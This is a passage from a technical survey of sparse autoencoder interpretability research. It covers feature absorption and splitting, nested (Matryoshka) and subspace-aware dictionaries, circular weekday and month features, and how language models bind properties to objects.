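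Latents above the threshold mostly increased the error, because the stitched SAE represented the same information twice. These are reconstruction latents, and the right test is to swap them for their counterparts. Swapping nearly always reduced the number of active latents. Sometimes one latent in the smaller SAE corresponded to several in the larger one, as expected from splitting. In other cases, a single latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, which suggests composition.

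Larger dictionaries therefore involve both swaps, which reduce the number of active latents, and novel latents, which increase it. This may explain why L0 stayed between about 42 and 44 as the dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, while the error fell by 40%.

Random variation in training can't explain all of this. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold.

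### Taking latents apart

If the latents in a large dictionary are combinations, we should be able to break them down, as Leask and colleagues did with "Einstein". They trained their second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of about four to rebuild each direction.

A latent for rugby, for example, broke down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with "R". A latent for the Android operating system broke down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with the closest latents from that SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

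To check whether the decompositions made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's description from the latents that used it, apparently including the one being tested.

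Leask and colleagues infer that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic, meaning they have smaller parts. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. By a rough estimate, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than 10% of a random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, so the decoder directions clearly share components.

However, the unexplained 45% of the variance is large. If the average decoder direction is close to zero, the typical remainder is about two thirds as long as the direction (the square root of 0.45). The remainder might consist of further parts that a dictionary of 2,304 latents had no room for. It might be noise from training either SAE. Or it might be something the model adds specifically for rugby, which neither "sports" nor "Ireland" supplies, in which case the model does have its own representation of the combination.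 The variance figure can't distinguish between these possibilities. That would require testing whether the remainder has a consistent effect on the model.

Even a perfect decomposition of a latent's decoder direction would not explain when the latent fires. The encoder determines that, and the meta-SAE takes only decoder directions as input. Suppose the rugby direction were exactly the sum of its four parts. The latent would still fire on rugby and not on golf, Irish politics or the word "rabbit", but the sum does not show that all four parts must occur together for the latent to fire.

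The same applies to what the latent does. A later neuron with a high threshold may respond to the full sum but not to any part alone, like the neuron in the first section that adds two numbers and subtracts 5. To show that the parts can replace the whole, researchers would need to write the parts into the running model, separately and together, and compare the effects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the meta-SAE experiments tested neither activations nor interventions.

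### How a general latent develops gaps

Composition can also damage latents that appear to work. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *A is for Absorption* while studying spelling in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They showed the model a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. They also trained linear probes to read the first letter from the residual stream at the word's token, and looked for SAE latents that did the same.

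One latent in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how many S-words it fires on with how rarely it fires on other words, was 0.81 out of 1. But it never fired on the token "short", although the probe classified it correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent specific to variants of the word "short" fired.

The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction. Removing it lowered the right letter's score relative to the average wrong letter by more than 6 logits, while removing any other latent changed this relative score by less than 0.5. Removing the "short" latent had no noticeable effect once Chanin and colleagues had deleted the probe's direction from it. They call this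 absorption because the specific latent has taken over the general latent's direction.

The cause is a hierarchy among features. "Short" always starts with S, but many S-words aren't "short". Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", again at right angles and with length one. The possible activations are then 0, f₁ and f₁ + f₂. Absorption can happen gradually:

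| Share of f₁ absorbed | Direction of the "short" latent (before rescaling) | "Starts with S" latent on "short" | "Short" latent on "short" | L1 on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | f₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half | f₂ + 0.5 f₁ | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| All | f₂ + f₁ | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

At every step, the two latents together reconstruct "short" perfectly, and the "starts with S" latent still fires at 1 on other S-words. Only L1 changes, falling throughout. Chanin and colleagues prove this for decoder directions of any length, where L1 falls from 2 to 1. The table requires decoder directions to have length one, so L1 falls by less.

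The final "short" latent is a composed latent, like "blue square", and has the same L1 of √2. Composing colours and shapes takes nine latents instead of six, but absorption takes no extra latents.

The proof compares only dictionaries along this one path, so it doesn't show that the best dictionary absorbs. Dorrell shows more generally that if one latent fires only while another is firing, some small change to the dictionary will reduce the loss, whatever the angle between their directions (unless the directions are identical). So an optimal dictionary can't contain both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that fires for every dog. It can split "dog" into breeds, or keep a "dog" latent that fires only for breeds without a latent of their own.

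Dorrell's test on a real SAE is consistent with this. Among 3,700 frequently active latents in a GPT-2 Small dictionary, no pair violated the condition on the kind of text used for training. On French Wikipedia, which the dictionary was not trained on, some pairs did violate it. For example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a latent for "as" or "like" was. So the absence of hierarchies in a dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks them.

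Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. In a toy dataset with four features, Chanin and colleagues let the specific feature occur without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the general feature was alone. They call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the general feature varied in strength, because the specific latent couldn't match every ratio between the two features and the general latent had to correct for the mismatch. When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all exactly.

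### Measuring absorption

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first had to separate it from harmless splitting. For example, one SAE had a latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a small "l", which together cover the same words as a single "starts with L" latent. Their metric therefore starts by collecting all the main latents for a letter, adding one at a time as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

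The next step is to find words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents. For each such word, the metric estimates the effect of removing each active latent. The word counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the second-largest. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

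Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in hundreds of open SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and in smaller sets they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, with average rates of up to about 0.35. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

These rates are rough. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and did not estimate the metric's false positive rate. They think the metric is more likely to undercount absorption, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It can't detect anything from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onwards, because attention has by then copied the letter to the final token. The metric also covers only spelling, where every word has a known right answer. It is much harder to measure whether latents for vaguer concepts such as deception have similar gaps,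 although those gaps would matter more to anyone using a latent as a warning signal.

The meta-SAE decompositions are a hint that absorption is also widespread in GPT-2 Small. The parts of the "rugby" latent included one for words starting with "R", and the parts of the "Einstein" latent included one for words starting with a capital "E". We would expect this if latents for particular words had absorbed the direction for their first letter.

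### Why tuning the SAE doesn't help

A weaker sparsity penalty reduces the reward for absorption, but any penalty above zero still rewards it. Weakening the penalty also makes the latents less precise. In Chanin and colleagues' results, SAEs with few active latents tended to have first-letter latents that rarely fired wrongly but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, the first-letter latents tended to catch more words but fire wrongly more often, and no setting matched the probe.

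A smaller dictionary has fewer specific latents that can absorb general features, but shrinking it can cause hedging. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains, a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its reconstruction error by merging correlated features into one latent. Shrinking the dictionary also doesn't remove the incentive for absorption between the general and specific latents that remain, because absorption takes no extra latents.

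### Nested dictionaries

The most developed remedy changes the reconstruction error instead of the penalty. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs of increasing size at once, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls. They all draw on one ordered list of latents, and the SAE of size m uses only the first m. In the notation used earlier, adapted from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), its reconstruction is

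$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i$$

Training reduces the errors of all these reconstructions together, so the early latents have to describe the activation reasonably well without the later ones.

Suppose "starts with S" is among the early latents and "short" is among the later ones. On the word "short", the small SAE has to approximate f₁ + f₂ without the "short" latent. If its "starts with S" latent fires, it misses f₂ and has a squared error of 1. If that latent is silent because of absorption, the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error but reduces the penalty by only 0.59 times its weight, so it lowers the total loss only if that weight exceeds about 1.7. Two latents that enter the list at the same step don't get this protection. One version of the method draws new sizes at random for every batch of training data, so the boundaries keep moving.

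*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, a summary of the same work, reports that Matryoshka SAEs had much lower rates of absorption and splitting than standard SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Their latents also shared less information with one another and were better for erasing a chosen concept. They reconstructed activations less accurately, although the language model's prediction loss was similar when it ran on the reconstructed activations.

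The resulting hierarchy may not belong to the model, because nesting rewards a dictionary for having general latents first and specific ones later, whether or not the model organises its features that way. The same doubt applies to *Tree SAE* (2026), which also trains SAEs to learn hierarchies. *C²R* (2026) instead penalises spreading one feature over several redundant latents. Another option, covered later, is to add decoder terms for interactions between latents.

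*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) ties the hierarchy more closely to the model by describing each feature as a group of MLP neurons that fire together. Repeating the procedure on the resulting features merges narrow ones into broad ones, such as "Javascript" and "Python" into "programming", which is the reverse of splitting. Features for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. The shared neurons are better evidence that "weekday" is a unit in the model than a shared decoder direction would be, because they are part of the model, while a decoder direction is part of a separately trained dictionary.

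### Is there one right dictionary?

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic. Novel latents are good evidence that small dictionaries aren't complete, but the meta-SAE is weaker evidence that large ones aren't atomic, for the reasons above. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever works best for the task. In their tests on eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size on the accuracy of the best single-latent classifier varied by dataset. They acknowledge that they have no method for predicting the right size and that they studied only two small models.

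Whether an SAE's latents are unique depends on when two latents count as the same. Leask and colleagues found a 94% match between SAEs of equal size by comparing decoder directions. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish this measure from two others: whether the latents fire on the same inputs, and whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way. They prove that even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly, two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together.

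Splitting can make similarity of direction and similarity of firing disagree. If a latent splits into two that keep its exact direction but each cover half of its activity, each one's firing pattern has a similarity of only 0.71 to the original's. In practice, the two measures often agree. Between two of Leask and colleagues' dictionaries, among pairs of latents with fairly similar directions, similarity of direction accounted for 87% of the variation in similarity of firing.

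Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a graded one. They weight each latent in proportion to its average squared activation. They then calculate how to redistribute the weights of one dictionary over the latents of another so that as much as possible goes to latents that fire on the same inputs. In two SAEs trained on the same small model from different random starting points, they found a pair of latents that both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but the transferred weight made up only 55% of the second's total, so the second latent covers almost everything the first does and something else as well.

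Two latents can also count as the same feature in one kind of text and as different features in another. Suvorikova and colleagues used the same SAEs to compare such shares in stories about animals and stories about families. In 91 of 120 comparisons, the shares differed by more than chance would explain. Even a high share doesn't show that the latents affect the model's output in the same way, so it can't replace an intervention.

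## Concepts that need several dimensions at once

A dictionary can also split a feature because the feature needs more than one dimension. Days of the week are the usual example. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is a seventh of a turn after the previous one, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78).

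Both coordinates are needed to give a day's position in the week. Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so it can't distinguish them. Nor does it determine the first coordinate of the following day, which is −0.22 after Tuesday and 1 after Sunday. The second coordinate is different for each day, but it puts the days in the order Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday.

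### What makes a feature multi-dimensional

Any two single-direction features span a plane, so a definition has to exclude unrelated pairs. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
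- **Mixture:** b is zero for some share of the inputs, so the inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and one group needs fewer dimensions.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 are irreducible. They aren't separable, because a first coordinate of 1 means the second must be 0, while a first coordinate of 0 means the second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, since a circle looks the same from every angle. They aren't a mixture either, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points, a negligible share of the whole.

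A feature is reducible if its coordinates are independent or if it is a mixture. Engels and colleagues treat the latitude and longitude of a place as independent, so they are reducible. They aren't a mixture, because places don't concentrate on one line. Breeds of dog are a mixture if each breed has its own direction, since the "poodle" coordinate is then zero for every other breed.

Strictly, the definition also rules out seven exact points on a circle, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the days. In practice, Engels and colleagues use graded versions of both conditions. One score is the mutual information between the two axes (how much information one gives about the other) at the rotation that makes it smallest. The other is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a line. With the paper's band width, seven exact points would score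 about 0.29 on this second measure. A good candidate has high mutual information and a low share of points inside the band.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues clustered SAE decoder directions by cosine similarity to find candidate multidimensional features. They expected a sparse SAE to cover a plane with many latents, where neighbouring latents point in similar directions. They then rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and scored the results in planes defined by the principal components, the directions of greatest variation.

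Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 Small, and the ones for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century came 9th, 28th and 15th. All three formed circles in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first measured overall intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. The researchers found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether few exist or their method missed them.

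Grouping latents by cosine similarity could well miss some multidimensional concepts, because two latents that span a plane can be at right angles, and latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, compared five ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three groups, while measures based on which latents fire together worked best.

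### Whether models calculate with them

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

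They then intervened on the activation at the weekday or month token, using a probe fitted to read a position on the circle. They moved that position to another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Intervening in the plane found by clustering SAE latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it moved the average logit difference between the original and the new answer to −2.01 (negative values favour the new answer), compared with −2.58 for the probe fitted directly. When they applied each layer-8 probe at layer 6, the SAE-based probe still reached −2.32, while the directly fitted one had almost no effect.

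These results show that the circle is enough for the model to identify the day or month named in the prompt, but not that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The model combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. They copied the relevant part of the layer-18 activation from month prompts into ordinary addition prompts. The model then output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Even for month prompts that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the same procedure gave the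 correct sum in 63% of interventions.

The model also represents these sums on circles, but with periods such as 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4 and 14 share a position. This result is therefore evidence against the month circle being the unit of calculation, but it supports the broader claim that models calculate with multi-dimensional features.

### A ring, or seven points?

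Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubted this interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

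Moving the activation halfway to the next day shifted the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the weekday plane, along the direction separating "early" from "late", shifted it by one to two hours. When a prompt was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days rather than falling between them.

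*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports a continuous interpretation, because distances along a curve fitted through the activations match distances between the resulting output distributions. But Gupta and colleagues found that moving around the weekday circle changes the output smoothly only when the intervention is close to the output. When they intervened at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The weekday feature is currently best described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They tested only weekdays, so features such as colour may still be continuous.

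Separate features can also form a circle, so the circular arrangement alone doesn't prove that a feature is multi-dimensional. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words that occur in a passage. The twelve months formed a circle because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. But the network had twelve separate features, and a linear readout recovered them almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The readout relied on dimensions that a plot of two principal components doesn't show. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that word embeddings form such shapes when how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them.

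Interventions are better evidence. Prieto and colleagues also examined a model trained on modular addition, where the inputs are uncorrelated, so co-occurrence can't explain the circles. Keeping only the circular coordinates of its embeddings left accuracy at 94%, while removing them reduced it to 3%. Engels and colleagues similarly show by intervention that two coordinates carry most of the information the model needs about the day, even with the rest of the activation set to its average.

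### Why single directions split such features

Suppose a feature fills a circle of radius 1, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time to reconstruct it. Changing how strongly a latent fires moves the reconstruction only along a single ray. If the error must stay below 0.1, each ray covers about 11.5 degrees of the circle, so the SAE needs 32 latents. Covering a sphere in three dimensions takes at least 400 latents, and in four dimensions at least 4,700. In this example, each extra dimension multiplies the number of latents by more than ten.

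Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If at most k latents can fire for a feature of dimension d, and k is less than d, the number of latents N must satisfy

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where t is the length of the activations, ε is the largest error allowed, and C doesn't depend on ε. The proof counts combinations. N latents form at most about N^k combinations of size k, and each covers a share of the sphere no larger than a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). Together they have to cover the feature, which gives the bound. For a six-dimensional feature with t/ε = 10, and leaving out C, the bound is 100,000 latents if one can fire at a time, 100 if two can, and 10 if three can. Once six can fire, six latents that may take either sign reconstruct the feature exactly.

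This last case limits how far the theorem applies to real SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi's SAEs for GPT-2 let about 120 latents fire at once, so they don't have to split a circle, although a sparsity penalty can still favor splitting it. In a test on synthetic activations, each made of four features, an SAE with 64 active latents used about 32 latents for each 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension, as expected when latents can't be negative. An SAE with 32 active latents used 647 and still reconstructed those features poorly. Both SAEs used about eight latents for each four-dimensional feature.

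The theorem also assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in every direction. Seven weekdays at fixed points don't fill a patch, and seven latents can reconstruct them exactly. A curve that winds through many dimensions doesn't fill one either, and the number of latents it needs grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The exponential growth therefore applies to features that vary freely in many dimensions, not to weekdays or months.

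SAEs can still split features when they don't have to. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that covering a toy circle with more latents slightly lowers the loss, possibly leaving fewer latents for rarer features. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs spread each feature over many overlapping latents. When the feature was the calendar year, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

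### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware SAE, sorts latents into groups. The encoder computes a vector for each group, and only the groups with the longest vectors stay active. The decoder then uses all the directions in each active group. Sparsity is measured by the number of active groups, so using a second direction within an active group doesn't reduce it. A separate penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within a group. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution under their training objective uses one group, but they have no such proof for activations that mix many features.

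They compared three standard kinds of SAE with a version of the same total size that has 4,096 groups of six directions and 20 groups active at a time. All were trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small.

| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average absorption, first letters | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Average absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
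| Language model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of explanations written by an AI model | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept families included weekdays, colours and animals. To identify a member, such as Tuesday, a classifier could use one group or up to six standard latents. The family absorption scores are harder to compare because they count a group of six directions as one unit but each standard latent separately. The advantage on first letters also depended on the settings. With half as many active latents, one standard SAE did slightly better (9.1% against 10.7%). Matryoshka SAEs had more first-letter absorption than ordinary ones in this comparison, the reverse of what Bussmann and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B.

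The groups also affect the model's behaviour. In Mistral 7B, removing one group's subspace at an earlier mention of a month reduced the probability of repeating a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing a random subspace had no effect. In prompts that mentioned no month, adding the group's average contribution at twice its normal strength raised the probability of a month name from 6% to 79%.

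### A plane is still linear

One objection is that circles don't contradict linear representation. A point at angle θ is cos θ times one direction plus sin θ times another, which is a weighted sum of fixed directions, and a linear probe can read both weights. Engels and colleagues agree, calling their features linear because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only because that subspace isn't a line. Their version of the hypothesis still describes an activation as a sum of features, each with its own small subspace. The evidence therefore counts against the assumption that each feature has a single direction, but not against the assumption that features add together.

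A concept can need several coordinates without interacting much with its context. Gupta and colleagues took short excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and replaced the day with each of the other six. Activations for the same day were widely scattered in the weekday plane, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this spread arose because each context shifted all seven days by the same amount. Subtracting that shared shift reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius. The remaining spread comes from the interaction between day and context and accounts for only about an eighth of the original variance, so although the weekday takes two coordinates, its effect within the plane mostly adds to that of the context.

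Weekday arithmetic, by contrast, does require an interaction. If we add one or two days to Monday or Tuesday, we can define the output as 1 when the answer is Wednesday and 0 otherwise. The output is then 1 for Monday plus two and Tuesday plus one, and 0 for the other two combinations, so the interaction is −2. No sum of a "Tuesday" effect and a "two days" effect can produce this pattern, however many dimensions each effect has.

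## How models record which property belongs to which object

A sum of features leaves out how they are arranged, so the duck and capybara vectors from the first section don't record which animal is on top. Likewise, the sum of blue, square, red and circle is the same for a blue square beside a red circle as for a red square beside a blue circle. Huang, Li and colleagues distinguish information about which features are present from information about which ones belong to the same object (*Formalizing the Binding Problem*, 2026). Recording the second kind is called binding. They study image models, but the same problem arises in language models whenever a text mentions two things of the same kind.

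In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in how well they can express directed relations such as "X is on Y". Wattenberg and Viégas survey the mechanisms researchers have proposed in reply. Most multiply vectors together, transform them with matrices, or link them across tokens.

### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky's 1990 proposal was to multiply. To bind a vector x to a vector y, one forms the outer product

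$$r = x\,y^{T}$$

which is a grid of numbers, with x_i times y_j in row i and column j. Let blue be (1, 0) and red (0, 1), and in a separate space for shapes, let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). A blue square and a red circle then give the left-hand grid, and a red square and a blue circle give the right-hand one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

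Multiplying a grid by the vector for "square" picks out its first column, which is blue on the left and red on the right. Each entry is nonzero only if a particular colour and shape occur in the same object, so the entry for blue squares has an interaction of 1. A model that bound features this way would give each combination its own representation.

The main drawback of binding two vectors with an outer product is size. Two vectors of 768 numbers, the width of GPT-2 Small, produce a grid of 589,824 numbers. A model could compress the grid back to 768 numbers and still recover both vectors approximately, but each pair of features would then have its own direction. With 1,000 features, there would be up to a million directions, most for pairs that occur too rarely for a dictionary to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that "inspiring architecture" may be too rare to find even when "inspiring"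 and "architecture" are each common enough.

There is little sign that language models do this. The survey cites largely negative results for CLIP, a model that links images and text, and some positive ones for recurrent networks, an older design. (PolySAE, which a later section covers, brings the idea into the dictionary instead.)

### Matrix binding

The second approach transforms each vector with its own fixed matrix and then adds the results:

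$$r = A x + B y$$

Let x be the vector for the animal on top and y the vector for the one underneath, and let r = Ax + By represent the pair. Suppose the duck vector is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the capybara vector is (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose also that A leaves a vector unchanged and B swaps its first two numbers with its last two. Then r is (1, 0, 0, 1) for a duck on a capybara and (0, 1, 1, 0) for a capybara on a duck. A later layer checks whether the duck is underneath by taking the inner product of r with B times the duck vector.

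A and B use separate dimensions here, but both slots can share the same space if A and B are random rotations. The directions Av_i and Bv_i for all the features are then still nearly at right angles. Sharing increases the reading error, because the space then holds twice as many directions.

Matrix binding is purely additive. It records which animal is on top by giving "duck on top" and "duck underneath" different directions. The two animals' contributions don't interact, so the method fails when one vector has to hold several pairs. If A marks colours and B marks shapes, a blue square and a red circle add up to A(blue + red) + B(square + circle), and so do a red square and a blue circle. A tensor product gives the two combinations different vectors. To distinguish them, matrix binding needs either new matrices for each object or a separate token for each.

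Attention heads do something similar, since each head multiplies whatever it copies by its own matrix before adding it to the residual stream. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) traces this through two successive heads. The stream at one position is then a sum of eight terms, for four tokens and their four positions, and a third head can read each term from its own subspace. The analogy isn't exact. Wattenberg and Viégas note that a real head's matrix can carry only part of a vector, and that different heads' matrices need not be nearly perpendicular to each other.

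### Echo features

If models use matrix binding, an SAE should find more than one latent for the same concept. Let x be a token's own vector and y a vector that an attention head copies in from another token, so that the result is z = x + Ay. Suppose there are m features with directions v_1 to v_m, and each is present in x with probability 1/m and, independently, in y with probability 1/m. Then

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,v_i + \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\,(A v_i)$$

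where each a_i and b_i is 1 or 0. If A is random, the directions Av_i are nearly at right angles to the directions v_i. The data therefore look exactly like sparse sums of 2m unrelated directions, and a good dictionary will find all 2m. For 1,000 concepts it would have 2,000 latents, with an average of two active at a time. Wattenberg and Viégas call v_i and Av_i echoes of each other. Lists of three items would give 3m latents.

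Such a dictionary would correctly separate "this word is toxic" from "the previous word was toxic", which are different properties, but it would lose the matrix A that connects all 1,000 pairs. Nothing in the SAE would show that the two toxicity latents are related. Wattenberg and Viégas stress that their setting is idealised. As a test, they suggest looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up a large number of latents in a real dictionary, which would be strong evidence for echoes.

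In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal notes from the company's interpretability team, Chris Olah proposes a similar idea. For any feature X, he defines prev(X), which means that X was present at the previous token, and say(X), which pushes the model towards an output that triggers X. He expects that the directions for these transformed features will often be linear transformations of X's direction, as in matrix binding.

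This compactly describes some well-known attention heads. A copy head turns X into say(X), and a previous-token head turns X into prev(X). An induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, uses both. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. At the second "Marie", the head attends to the earlier position with prev(Marie), which is "Curie", and writes say(Curie).

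Olah reports no measurements, and the notes are meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) provides suggestive evidence from GPT-2 Small, where one subspace seems to hold the current token and another the previous token. This is consistent with prev(X), but it doesn't establish that one matrix maps the current-token directions onto the previous-token directions.

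### Why the best probe may be a poor steering direction

Echoes could also explain why the direction that best predicts a model's behaviour sometimes differs from the one that best changes it. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token, so that t_i becomes t_i + At_{i−1}. If v is the direction for toxic content, then after this layer v means that the current token is toxic, and Av means that the previous token was toxic.

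A probe trained on many tokens might learn the direction v + Av. But researchers often train a probe on only the last token of each prompt. If that token is always a harmless word such as "the", v is never present and the probe learns Av alone. Such a probe may predict toxic continuations very well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that later layers score the risk of a toxic next word as 0.9 times the amount of v plus 0.1 times that of Av. On a toxic word that follows another toxic word, the score is 1. Removing Av, the probe's direction, lowers the score only to 0.9, while removing v lowers it to 0.1. The best intervention subtracts both, in proportions that can only be found by experiment.

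The survey cites several reports of probes that predict well but steer badly. These reports are weak evidence for echoes, because a probe that has picked up any spurious correlation will also steer badly.

### Binding IDs

A model can also leave the two items at their own tokens and give them matching labels. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about one of them. They proposed that the model marks Alice and France with one label, or binding ID, and Bob and Thailand with another. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country whose ID matches his. In their notation, lightly adapted, the activations are

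$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where e is the entity (Alice), a is the attribute (France), and k is the number of the pair. The f vectors carry the content and the b vectors carry the ID.

If this is right, it should be possible to swap the IDs without changing the content. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the activations of second and first countries over 500 samples, so that the countries' content cancelled out and only b_A(1) − b_A(0) remained. They then added this difference to the first country's activation in a new text and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for people. The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy, measured against the original text. The score compares only the two candidate answers, so guessing would give about 0.5.

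| Intervention | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swap both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Accuracy was near zero because the model consistently gave the other person's city instead of answering at random. Swapping both sets of IDs restored the right answers.

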